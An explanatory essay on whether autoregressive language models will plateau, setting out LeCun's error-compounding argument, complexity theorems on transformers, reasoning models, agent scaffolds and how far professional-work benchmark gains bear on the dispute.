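# Do gains on professional-work benchmarks show whether autoregressive language models will plateau?

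## How autoregressive language models work and why their limits are disputed

An autoregressive language model produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all developed from such models. Since 2022 some researchers have argued that the method will level off well short of human intelligence. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections). LeCun spent twelve years at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build a different kind of AI.

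LeCun has not softened his opinion. In April 2026 he told a lecture audience that the AI industry was betting hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and that this was "complete BS". The phrase "dead end", often used for his position, is in this case the wording of the summary in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Meanwhile, the models' scores on tests built from professional work have climbed steeply. A method can improve quickly right up to the level at which it stops, so it is unclear how much can be inferred from the climb about where that level is, or whether there is one. Part of the answer depends on what the models consist of, because much of the machinery behind the recent scores was missing or rudimentary when LeCun first made his claim.

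### Generating text one token at a time

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Tokens can also stand for image patches or segments of speech, as LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, pointed out. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, commonly tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given a sequence, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is its estimate of how likely that token is to come next. Multiplying the estimates along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

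p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token in position t, the vertical bar means "given", and ∏ means the product of the terms for positions 1 to n. The formula is called the autoregressive factorisation, and the models are named after it.

Generating text uses the same formula, one token at a time. Suppose the text so far is "The invoice is", and the model gives probability 0.6 to "due", 0.3 to "overdue" and 0.1 to "attached" (the numbers are invented). The software draws one of the three at random in those proportions, which is called sampling. If it draws "due", the model runs again on "The invoice is due" and gives 0.5 to "on", 0.3 to "today" and 0.2 to "in". The chance of getting "due today" is therefore 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. If the first draw had been "overdue", every later token would have followed from that word, even if the invoice was not late, because the basic procedure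 never goes back to delete a token. LeCun bases his best-known technical objection on this point, arguing that a small chance of error at each token compounds over a long answer.

The factorisation does not by itself limit how capable a model can be, because it is an identity of probability theory that holds for any distribution over sequences, including one that would generate flawless legal opinions. Any limit would have to come from how well a network of finite size can estimate each term, from what the training data contain, or from parts of the world that sequences of tokens represent badly.

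### From a text predictor to an agent

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. For each position, the training program computes the loss, −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and adjusts the network to make the loss smaller on average. The loss is about 1.2 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.3, and about 0.5 if it gave it 0.6. The data run to about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read, according to figures from LeCun reported by the technology news site The Decoder. The resulting model continues text plausibly. It will answer a question if an answer is the likely continuation, but it may just as well add more questions.

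In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the training program adjusts the model's probabilities to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the version that shaped the first popular chatbots, the scores came from people. Communications of the ACM describes how a large team rated a model's responses to sample queries and engineers then trained a second network to predict the rating a person would give. That second network can score far more attempts than any team could. In a later version, the score comes from a checker, which is a program or person that can tell whether work is correct. Examples include a test suite that runs the model's code and a proof checker that verifies each line of a proof.

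After this stage the model still outputs one token at a time, and the factorisation still describes its output. But its probabilities now tend to favour text that earned high scores, and no longer estimate what a writer on the internet would have put next. "Next-word predictor" is therefore a rather misleading description of what the model's makers trained it to do, although it accurately describes how the model produces text.

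Another addition is having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, which LeCun listed among its weaknesses in his Harvard slides. Written reasoning partly overcomes this limit. Asked for 17 × 24, a model that must answer immediately has to predict "408" directly. If it can first write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68", it replaces one hard prediction with several easy ones, and later tokens can depend on the intermediate results. The model can also write that a step was wrong and try another. Reinforcement learning and written reasoning strengthen each other, because even when only the final answer is checked, training rewards the reasoning habits that tend to produce correct answers.

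The last part is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can work as an agent. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to run a program's tests. The scaffold runs the tests and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. A long job may repeat this loop hundreds of times. In terms of the formula, the model then conditions on many tokens it did not write, which come from the files, search results and error messages that its actions brought back.

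### What existed when the claim was first made

The claim developed between August 2022 and the spring of 2023. Browning and LeCun argued in *AI and the limits of language*, an August 2022 essay in the magazine Noema, that a system trained on words and sentences alone will never reach a human level of understanding. At a debate in New York the following March, LeCun criticized the autoregressive method itself. In *A Philosophical Dive into Deep Learning*, audience member muhtasham (2023) recorded LeCun's prediction that nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models in five years' time, which would be March 2028.

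Pretraining was mature by then, and reinforcement learning from human ratings was already in commercial use. Researchers had shown in early 2022 that prompting a model to write out its steps improved its answers, but this changed only the prompt. Models trained at scale by reinforcement learning to reason at length reached the public only in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1. Scaffolds were still enthusiasts' projects. Auto-GPT, which ran a model in a loop to pursue a goal, appeared in the same month as the New York debate and often got stuck. A year later, LeCun still had good reason to list the use of tools, such as search engines and calculators, among the things language models did badly.

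The scope of LeCun's claim is less clear than the slogans suggest. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), an attendee's notes on a talk he gave in May 2023, records him as saying that the problem lay in the autoregressive part and that a planner or a chain of thought on top could solve it. The notes may have oversimplified what he said, but he made a similar exception in his own slides of March 2024, where he called the flaw "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If training a model to reason and then putting it in a scaffold counts as a major redesign, the systems of 2026 fall partly outside his original claim; otherwise, they test it directly.

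### Tests built from professional work

A professional-work benchmark is a fixed set of tasks modelled on paid work, such as repairing a fault in a real piece of software, building a financial model from a folder of accounts, or drafting a memo on a point of law. Graders compare each result with what an experienced practitioner produced, or mark it against an expert's list of what a good answer must contain. These benchmarks require a finished piece of work, whereas professional examinations mostly test knowledge and short arguments. However, the tasks come with the materials supplied and the standard of success already set, and much paid work does not.

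### The two views

The ceiling view is that the autoregressive approach will level off before it reaches human-level ability in all areas. Its best-known proponents are LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had spent much of a decade on the limits of deep learning when Fortune (2022) interviewed him about language models. As a remedy, Marcus would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, while LeCun wants world models. These are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions, so that a machine can test a plan before acting on it.

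LeCun argues that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, but he does not call them useless, and his 2024 slides say that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called language models an "off-ramp" from the road to intelligent machines, though he admitted that their success had surprised him and others in the field. In its strongest form, the argument is roughly that language is unusually easy to predict, because it comes in discrete units from a finite list and people have already done the work of putting what they know into it. The physical world has no such list, and a system that has mastered descriptions of the world may still be unable to foresee what its own actions will do. On this account, high scores on written work are to be expected, because the method suits symbols and little else.

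The continuation view is that autoregressive language models, with ordinary improvements, will not plateau below human level. Adam Brown argued for it in a public debate with LeCun at Pioneer Works, a cultural centre in New York, while LeCun was still at Meta. According to Pioneer Works' *Scientific Controversies*, Brown is a physicist who leads a Google DeepMind team working on language model reasoning and is a core contributor to Gemini.

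According to The Decoder, Brown compared training a language model to evolution. Evolution has one simple rule, to leave more offspring, and at sufficient scale that rule produced eyes and brains. Reducing prediction error is also a simple rule, and he argued that we can infer little from its simplicity about how complicated the result can become. He offered two pieces of evidence that models do more than imitate: they solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and researchers who examine the networks find internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign of saturation and expected models to keep improving with more data and computing power.

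The analogy removes an objection but doesn't prove the conclusion, since many simple rules run at enormous scale and produce nothing of interest. The Olympiad results are stronger evidence, and they count against the idea that the models only retrieve what they have read. However, they come from a field in which a right answer is unusually easy to recognise, and LeCun could accept them all without changing his position, as he more or less has. At a briefing in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old manages without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He added that no car can yet drive itself everywhere without human help, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees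 Korea's role in developing world model*).

LeCun had been saying part of this all along, and the ten-year-old and the teenage driver both appear in his 2024 slides. But his treatment of mathematics has changed. In March 2024 he listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things that autoregressive models were not good for. By October 2026, in Nam's account, he was naming mathematics, along with coding, as a field of predictable sequences in which next-word prediction excels. This change could mean that the theory has become more precise about where the limit lies, or that the limit has been moved to fit the evidence. His statements do not settle which, but the results support a limit less strongly if it was moved after they were known than if it was set beforehand.

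LeCun and Brown were also arguing about slightly different claims. If a model did every desk job as well as the best professionals but could never load a dishwasher, LeCun would be right, because the model would not have reached human level at every kind of task. But most of what Brown predicted would also have come true, and the model would have nearly all the abilities that professional-work benchmarks are designed to measure.

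## What counts as the autoregressive approach and what counts as a ceiling

The meaning of "autoregressive models will plateau" depends on what counts as the autoregressive approach and what kind of ceiling is meant. People use at least four meanings of each, so the sentence has at least sixteen possible readings. A rise in benchmark scores is relevant to only some of them.

### Four meanings of "the autoregressive approach"

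The narrowest meaning is a way of writing, one token at a time, and it is the target of LeCun's objection that errors compound.

"The autoregressive approach" can also mean training by next-token prediction. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* argues for treating training and generation separately, because each can fail on its own. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but in use it has to continue from its own output. It can therefore do well in training by relying on correct tokens that it will not have later. The paper describes a small, easily learned planning task on which both a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, failed in this way, so the fault probably lay in the training.

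People also use "autoregressive" loosely for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes every token through a fixed stack of layers, most of which mix in information from earlier tokens. A transformer with 100 layers does 100 rounds of processing before it produces the next token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a point of tax law.

In its broadest sense, the autoregressive approach is the whole current programme of pretraining, reinforcement learning, written reasoning, and scaffolds with tools and memory. AI companies are spending their money on this programme, so it is presumably what LeCun had in mind when he mocked the industry's bet. But if the definition expands to include every new idea that works, the claim that the approach has no ceiling becomes untestable. A workable boundary is to count a system as autoregressive only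 if a model that writes tokens still decides what to do next. This excludes a system that chooses its actions by searching through a world model's predictions, even if it uses a language model to report the results.

### Where the hard cases fall

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Such a model still writes token by token and clearly belongs to the current programme, but next-token prediction is only part of its training. Someone who thinks that next-token training alone has a ceiling can therefore accept everything Astra does without contradiction.

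When an agent consults a proof checker, it is hard to decide whether the checker counts as part of the system. The model writes its proof token by token, but the checker accepts or rejects the proof as a whole, and the agent can try again until one passes. Miranda's *Why Energy-Based Models* (2026), a draft post on Stanford's computer science site, compares the checker of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to an energy-based model. Such models, which LeCun has long favoured, give a complete object a single score. Miranda thinks the comparison worth making is between autoregressive models with and without a checker.

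An agent that combines a model with a checker can do something the model cannot do alone. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that, if P ≠ NP, there are cases where no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the outputs that a checker accepts. (P ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.) Filtering may still be slow, because the agent might have to throw away an enormous number of attempts. But the theorem is a good reason to count the agent under the whole programme, and only its model under the narrower meanings.

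A looped model runs each token through the same layers more than once, which complicates the idea of a fixed number of layers. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explained the design using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. Each token goes through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again, so it gets 44 rounds of processing from the stored weights of 22 layers. Nanbeige always uses two passes, while other designs let the network choose how many passes each token gets, usually up to a maximum.

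GPT-6 Astra may be a looped model. The phrase "lightly looped" comes from Latent Space, a newsletter whose writers had early access to Astra, not from OpenAI. Neither OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, nor the system card's section on training mentions looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote only that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thought looping highly likely, but noted that twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If Kahn paraphrased them correctly, the researchers acknowledged that Astra uses some looping.

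Kahn also wrote that the only natural language a looped model produces is its final answer. That does not fit Astra, which writes out a chain of thought, according to its system card. Looping adds computation before each token, and the model can still write out its reasoning.

The rumour matters less to the classification than it seems, because Astra writes token by token either way. If its depth is at most double GPT-4's, it is also still a fixed-depth network in theorists' sense, because its depth can't grow with the length of the problem. If depth could grow that way, looping might replace written reasoning altogether. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can perform the deterministic computations that written reasoning makes possible, in the same number of iterations.

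A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and fills in or revises many positions at once, over several passes. It learns by restoring tokens hidden during training. It therefore doesn't write token by token or train on next-token prediction, although most such models use a transformer with a fixed number of layers. Whether it belongs to the current programme is partly a matter of judgement. If a company put one in the same scaffold as current models and trained it on the same tasks, most people would probably say that the programme had changed a component.

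| Case | Writes token by token | Trained by next-token prediction | Transformer of fixed depth | Part of the current programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Yes | In part | Usually | Yes |
| Agent with a proof checker | The model does, but the checker judges whole proofs | In part | The model only | Yes |
| Looped model | Yes | At least in part | Yes, if the number of loops has a limit | Yes |
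| Diffusion language model | No | No | Usually | Arguably |

### Four kinds of ceiling

The strongest kind of ceiling is impossibility, where no system of the given type could do the task, whatever its size and training. A plateau is a score that stops rising however much developers spend. Under a cost ceiling, gains remain possible, but each costs so much more than the last that progress becomes very slow. A domain ceiling stops progress in some fields but not in others.

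A claim about a plateau has to specify which resource is being increased. Raschka described a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and an adjustable number of loops. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest continuation of a short passage, its performance largely levelled off after about eight loops. On school mathematics problems and short programming tasks, it kept improving beyond that. The HellaSwag plateau was therefore a plateau in the number of loops, and the same model did not show it on the other tests. In separate experiments that Raschka summarised, adding loops barely changed how much information a model could store, while adding parameters increased it.

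Cost ceilings move as chips get cheaper and training recipes improve. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third brought gains too small to justify the computation, but either change could reverse that decision. Looping is itself an attempt to cut costs, though the savings may be modest. Kahn mentioned savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, but a September 2026 study in Raschka's survey estimated that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation than ordinary models to reach the same prediction error, when the two are matched on several measures of resource use.

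A table of scores can leave out such changes. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If the concern is a cost ceiling, the time saved matters at least as much as the gain of about seven points.

LeCun's present position, which concedes mathematics and coding, is closest to a domain ceiling, and tests made from office work can hardly touch it.

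### What the theorems rule out

Most of the theorems concern impossibility. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, started from a known weakness. A transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers and a manageable number of components can solve for inputs of any length. This almost certainly excludes some tasks that look easy. Suppose there is a ball under one of five cups, and the input is a list of swaps. Following the ball takes one small step per swap, but if the list is long enough, a network of fixed depth cannot reliably give the final position in one go. ("Almost certainly" is needed because the proof rests on an unproved but widely believed conjecture about complexity classes.)

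Written reasoning removes the obstacle. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, every step is trivial. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such steps add. Let n be the length of the input, t(n) the number of written steps, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. Their main result includes these bounds:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

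TIME is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve within the given number of steps, and SPACE is the set it can solve within the given amount of memory, both ignoring constant factors. The left-hand part means that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t steps of its own. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains very little. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can follow the cups and do every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it grows as a power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the ones that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, states that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on written steps.

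To decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another, Merrill and Sabharwal's method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length. For a network that takes 1,000 tokens to describe, that is on the order of a million steps. They judged that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps was "likely intractable in practice", so what had been an impossibility became a practical limit on compute. Three years later, Latent Space's testers reported that Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent's thread, so what counts as intractable evidently changes over time.

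Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that autoregressive models have a limit that adding layers does not remove. One example is a collection of texts that each contain a logic puzzle followed by a correct solution. A puzzle is a formula such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)", and a solution makes each letter true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a solution is quick. But after writing a puzzle, an autoregressive model must know whether any solution begins with "true" to give the right probability for the first value. Answering that for every puzzle is as hard as solving the puzzles, and no known method solves all of them without its running time growing exponentially with the number of letters in the worst case.

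Under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no amount of data or training computation overcomes this limit unless the number of parameters grows faster than any power of the text's length. The limit applies even to approximate probabilities. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that finding the most probable complete text can remain hard even when each next-token probability is quick to compute.

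This theorem does not strongly support the ceiling view. Lin and colleagues assumed that the model does a limited amount of computation for each token and writes no hidden intermediate tokens. They showed that allowing hidden tokens removes the limit, because the model can generate a solution first and then write a puzzle to fit it. To solve a puzzle that somebody else has set, a reasoning model would in the worst case need an astronomical number of steps, but so would any other known method. The energy-based models they offered as an alternative can recognise every correct text but have no efficient way of producing one. People cannot solve large puzzles of this kind quickly either, so the theorem is no reason to expect language models to stop below human level.

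### Why "can compute" does not mean "will learn"

Other researchers, however, have proved that autoregressive models can compute anything a computer can. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used a Lag system, a very simple machine from 1963. The machine reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, deletes the first symbol and repeats. They built one with 2,027 rules that can run any program. Then they found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly, with the randomness in its sampling switched off. The prompted model could therefore also run any program if it had an endless string to work on.

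Universality, proved in 2024, does not settle the dispute in favor of the continuation view, because a network that cannot finish a sentence is as universal as one that can draft a contract. In a follow-up, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved that Llama 4, Meta's open model, is universal, using 1,857 rules, and then proved the same for networks with random weights and no training. They trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols going in and out, but left the networks themselves unchanged. They concluded that training adds "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that makes the model do what the user wants.

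Lewandowski and colleagues also concluded that the failures other researchers had reported could not come from inherent computational limits. That is fair, but even a computationally universal model will keep failing at legal work if no feasible training or prompt ever brings out the ability.

It is also unclear which system some of the proofs describe. According to *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, many of them concern a family of models whose context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or numerical precision grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, let the precision grow slowly with the length of the text. A deployed model is one fixed network with some method of managing its context, so the scaffold has to supply the memory. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, now lets Astra keep notes from one context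 window to the next and search earlier windows. The universality of a deployed system therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) deals more directly with what a model will learn. Malach proves that even a linear next-token predictor, one of the simplest models, can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, given the right training data. In one experiment, a 775-million-parameter network without a transformer's attention layers learned to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained for arithmetic.

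But the data must spell out the intermediate steps, which Malach conceded is "often impractical". If the data contain only questions and final answers, no algorithm can efficiently learn every such function, a result that goes back to 1984.

Records of professional work mostly contain final answers. When a lawyer rewrites a clause because she senses it will cause trouble, the file shows the new wording but not the reasoning that led to it. Reinforcement learning can discover useful intermediate steps by trial and error when the result can be scored, but none of these theorems guarantees that it will find them with a practical amount of compute.

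### Which claims a benchmark gain can touch

A benchmark cannot test the impossibility theorems because it has a fixed number of tasks of limited length, and the theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. Lin and colleagues noted that a large enough lookup table can reproduce any distribution up to a given length, so any benchmark score is compatible with their result. A score can, however, refute a forecast that systems of some type will never do a particular task.

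What a score can show also depends on the type of system that earned it. Nearly all the current high-scoring systems combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, so their gains cannot refute a ceiling on next-token training alone. The TC⁰ limit applies to answers without written steps, so an agent's score on a long job does not test it. Claims about the network's depth are also harder to test with closed models such as Astra, because outsiders cannot inspect their design. The grid below assumes a sound test and a typical 2026 agent.

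| Meaning of the approach | Impossibility | Plateau | Cost ceiling | Domain ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token writing | Yes, for tasks solved without a checker's help | Yes: a plateau must lie at or above the new score, unless a checker did the lifting | Only if the cost is known | Only within the domains tested |
| Next-token training alone | No | No | No | No |
| Transformer of fixed depth | Not for answers without written steps | Only if the design is known | Only if design and cost are known | Only if the design is known, within the domains tested |
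| Whole current programme | Yes, for the tasks solved | Yes: a plateau must lie at or above the new score | Only if the cost is known | Only within the domains tested |

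## The argument that errors multiply as outputs get longer

A model that writes token by token never goes back to delete one, and LeCun's best-known objection starts there. A slide in LeCun's 2024 lecture shows a tree of every possible sequence of tokens, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the model out of the smaller tree. If e is the same at every token, and a model that has left never gets back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

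P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For any e above zero, this probability falls towards zero as n grows. If e is 1%, an answer of 69 tokens, or about fifty words, has an even chance of being correct. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 693 tokens has the same chance. For a million-token answer to have an even chance, e would have to be about 7 in 10 million.

### The premises

Nobody disputes the algebra. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes e is constant, errors are independent, and no later token can repair an error. The argument also makes a more basic assumption, that there is a definite set of correct answers and an error is a token that takes the output outside it.

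The first assumption depends on how the set of correct answers is defined. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 398" and then "no, that should be 408". If the first line took it outside the set, then the set excludes every text in which a writer makes a slip and fixes it, although a teacher who marks only the final answer would include such texts. If the first line left the model inside the set, then e counts only errors that no later step can repair, which makes it much smaller than the rate of ordinary slips and much harder to measure. The argument sounds strongest when e is as high as the rate of ordinary slips and counts only unrecoverable errors, but there is no justification for assuming both.

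The probability of a correct answer is the product of all the terms (1 − eₜ), where eₜ is the chance of leaving the correct set at token t, given that everything before it was correct. This holds whether or not errors are independent, so the result depends on how eₜ changes along the text. If eₜ were 1% divided by the token's position (0.5% at the second token, 0.1% at the tenth), a million-token answer would still be correct about 87% of the time. If eₜ started at 1% and rose, the answer would be correct less often than LeCun's formula predicts for a constant 1% error rate.

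### Whether the error rate stays constant

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that e varies enormously from token to token. Most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and from what the text has already settled. A few carry the content, such as a figure, a "not", or the name of the party who owes the money. They cite work by Fang and colleagues, who found that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If k of the n tokens are key tokens in this sense, with their own error rate, the formula becomes

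P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non, the error rate on the other tokens, approaches zero as context builds up.

If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, this slows the decay but leaves it exponential. With e_key at 1%, no errors anywhere else and k at 9% of n, the chance of a correct answer falls to one half at about 770 tokens instead of 69. Avoiding exponential decay requires a further hypothesis, that k grows more slowly than n. Over a million tokens, the same 1% rate would give a correct answer 87% of the time if k grew as the natural logarithm of n, but only 0.004% of the time if k grew as the square root of n. Arbuzov and colleagues also consider the case where k stops growing, so that length no longer matters. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. A k that stops growing is believable for an essay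 defending one thesis, but hard to believe for bookkeeping, where every entry is a new chance to get something wrong.

The error rate may also rise as an output gets longer. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post from a 2023 debate on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commenter called Razied, who recast LeCun's argument as a problem with imitation, in which a model trained on human text has to continue its own text. Suppose the model writes in a chess commentary that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model has had little practice at recovering from it. It continues as if the queen were gone, which takes it further from anything it has seen. Razied blamed learning by pure imitation and thought the problem would disappear if the training data contained enough of the model's own mistakes followed by corrections. Razied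 also thought that such a data set would have to be many times larger than the internet.

The debate also produced a mathematical version of the argument. Let p be the distribution of human text and q that of the model's text. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−n·H(p)) under p, where H is the entropy per token, a measure of unpredictability. A typical text from the model has a probability of about exp(−n·[D(q‖p) + H(q)]) under p, where D measures how far q departs from p. If the bracketed sum is larger than H(p), the model's texts become exponentially less probable than human ones as they get longer. But an improbable text need not be bad, as the post's author replied, because the aim is for each step to make sense, not to reproduce what a particular person would have written. The inequality can also fail, because a model that always picks a likely word can produce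 text that is more probable than typical human writing, though duller.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors lead to more errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only in carrying it out. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, answering without written reasoning, got the first turn right. Within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

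Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so e was not constant. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the chat history at a chosen rate. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed almost perfectly with a long, error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy, much as Razied had described.

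The effect vanished in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, so removing it did not require Razied's impossible data set. These models' accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in front of them, or the models may have reasoned about each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning. Models without such training also improved when the researchers deleted the earlier turns, which gives the second reason some support. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully fix the problem.

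Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested could not get beyond six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps. A running sum is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order. The researchers call success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

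### Mistakes that can be repaired

In the LessWrong debate, the writer Gwern replied to LeCun that "inner monologue works". Written reasoning lets a model correct itself, so its chance of being wrong can go up and then come down, whereas under the formula it can only go up. Another participant accepted this as an answer to the claim about factual errors but thought that drift away from human text remained a problem.

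Miranda proposes a simple way to build repair into the model. At any moment the system is either on track or off track. At each step it goes off track with probability e if it is on, and gets back with probability r if it is off. Starting on track, its chance of being on track after n steps is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. When r is above zero, the second term shrinks toward zero as the output gets longer, leaving only the first. If e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the system makes a mistake once in a hundred steps on average and takes an average of ten steps to fix it. The probability of being correct then levels off at 0.1/0.11, or about 91%, however long the job is.

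Some mistakes cannot be fixed, though. An agent may delete the only copy of a file, pay an invoice twice or send a confidential draft to the wrong client. Suppose that each step also has a 0.1% chance of such an error, whether or not the system is on track. The chance of being on track at the end is then the earlier figure multiplied by 0.999ⁿ, which again falls towards zero as the number of steps grows.

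| Steps | No repair (e = 1%) | With repair (r = 10%) | With repair and a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 33% |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 91% | 0.004% |

In the last column, the decay depends on the rate of unrecoverable errors and hardly at all on the rate of ordinary slips. LeCun's argument therefore still holds in a narrower form, for actions that nobody can undo. The scaffold partly determines how much this limits an agent, because backups, drafts and a person's approval before anything leaves the organization make unrecoverable errors recoverable.

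To repair an error, an agent also has to notice it. If an agent misreads its instructions in the first hour and does everything afterwards consistently with the misreading, it could start again, but nothing prompts it to. Failed tests can alert an agent to a mistake in a program, but a memo that answers the wrong question may give no sign of the mistake until the client reads it. Errors that go unnoticed lower r, and with r at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the system in the table would settle at 9% instead of 91%.

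### How agents' success falls with length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and ran each several times, for a total of 23,392 episodes. In the standard scaffold, the mean success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on those of five to thirty minutes, 50.5% on those of thirty minutes to two hours and 52.1% on longer ones. The three most reliable models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still completed about 80% of the longest tasks.

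Khanal and colleagues concluded that success falls faster than the geometric decay in LeCun's formula, but their figures only partly support this. Treating a task in the third group as four times as long as a short one, they calculated that Qwen3 30B should have succeeded 33% of the time, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. The same calculation predicts 74% for DeepSeek V3, which reached 85%. Eight of the ten models did better on the third group than geometric decay predicts, although most did worse than predicted on the next-shorter group. Success therefore tended to drop steeply at first and then level off, which doesn't fit (1 − e)ⁿ.

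Human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs, which is part of the problem. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. On a scale that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. All the runs also had a cap on steps and tokens, which could have stopped some agents that would have recovered.

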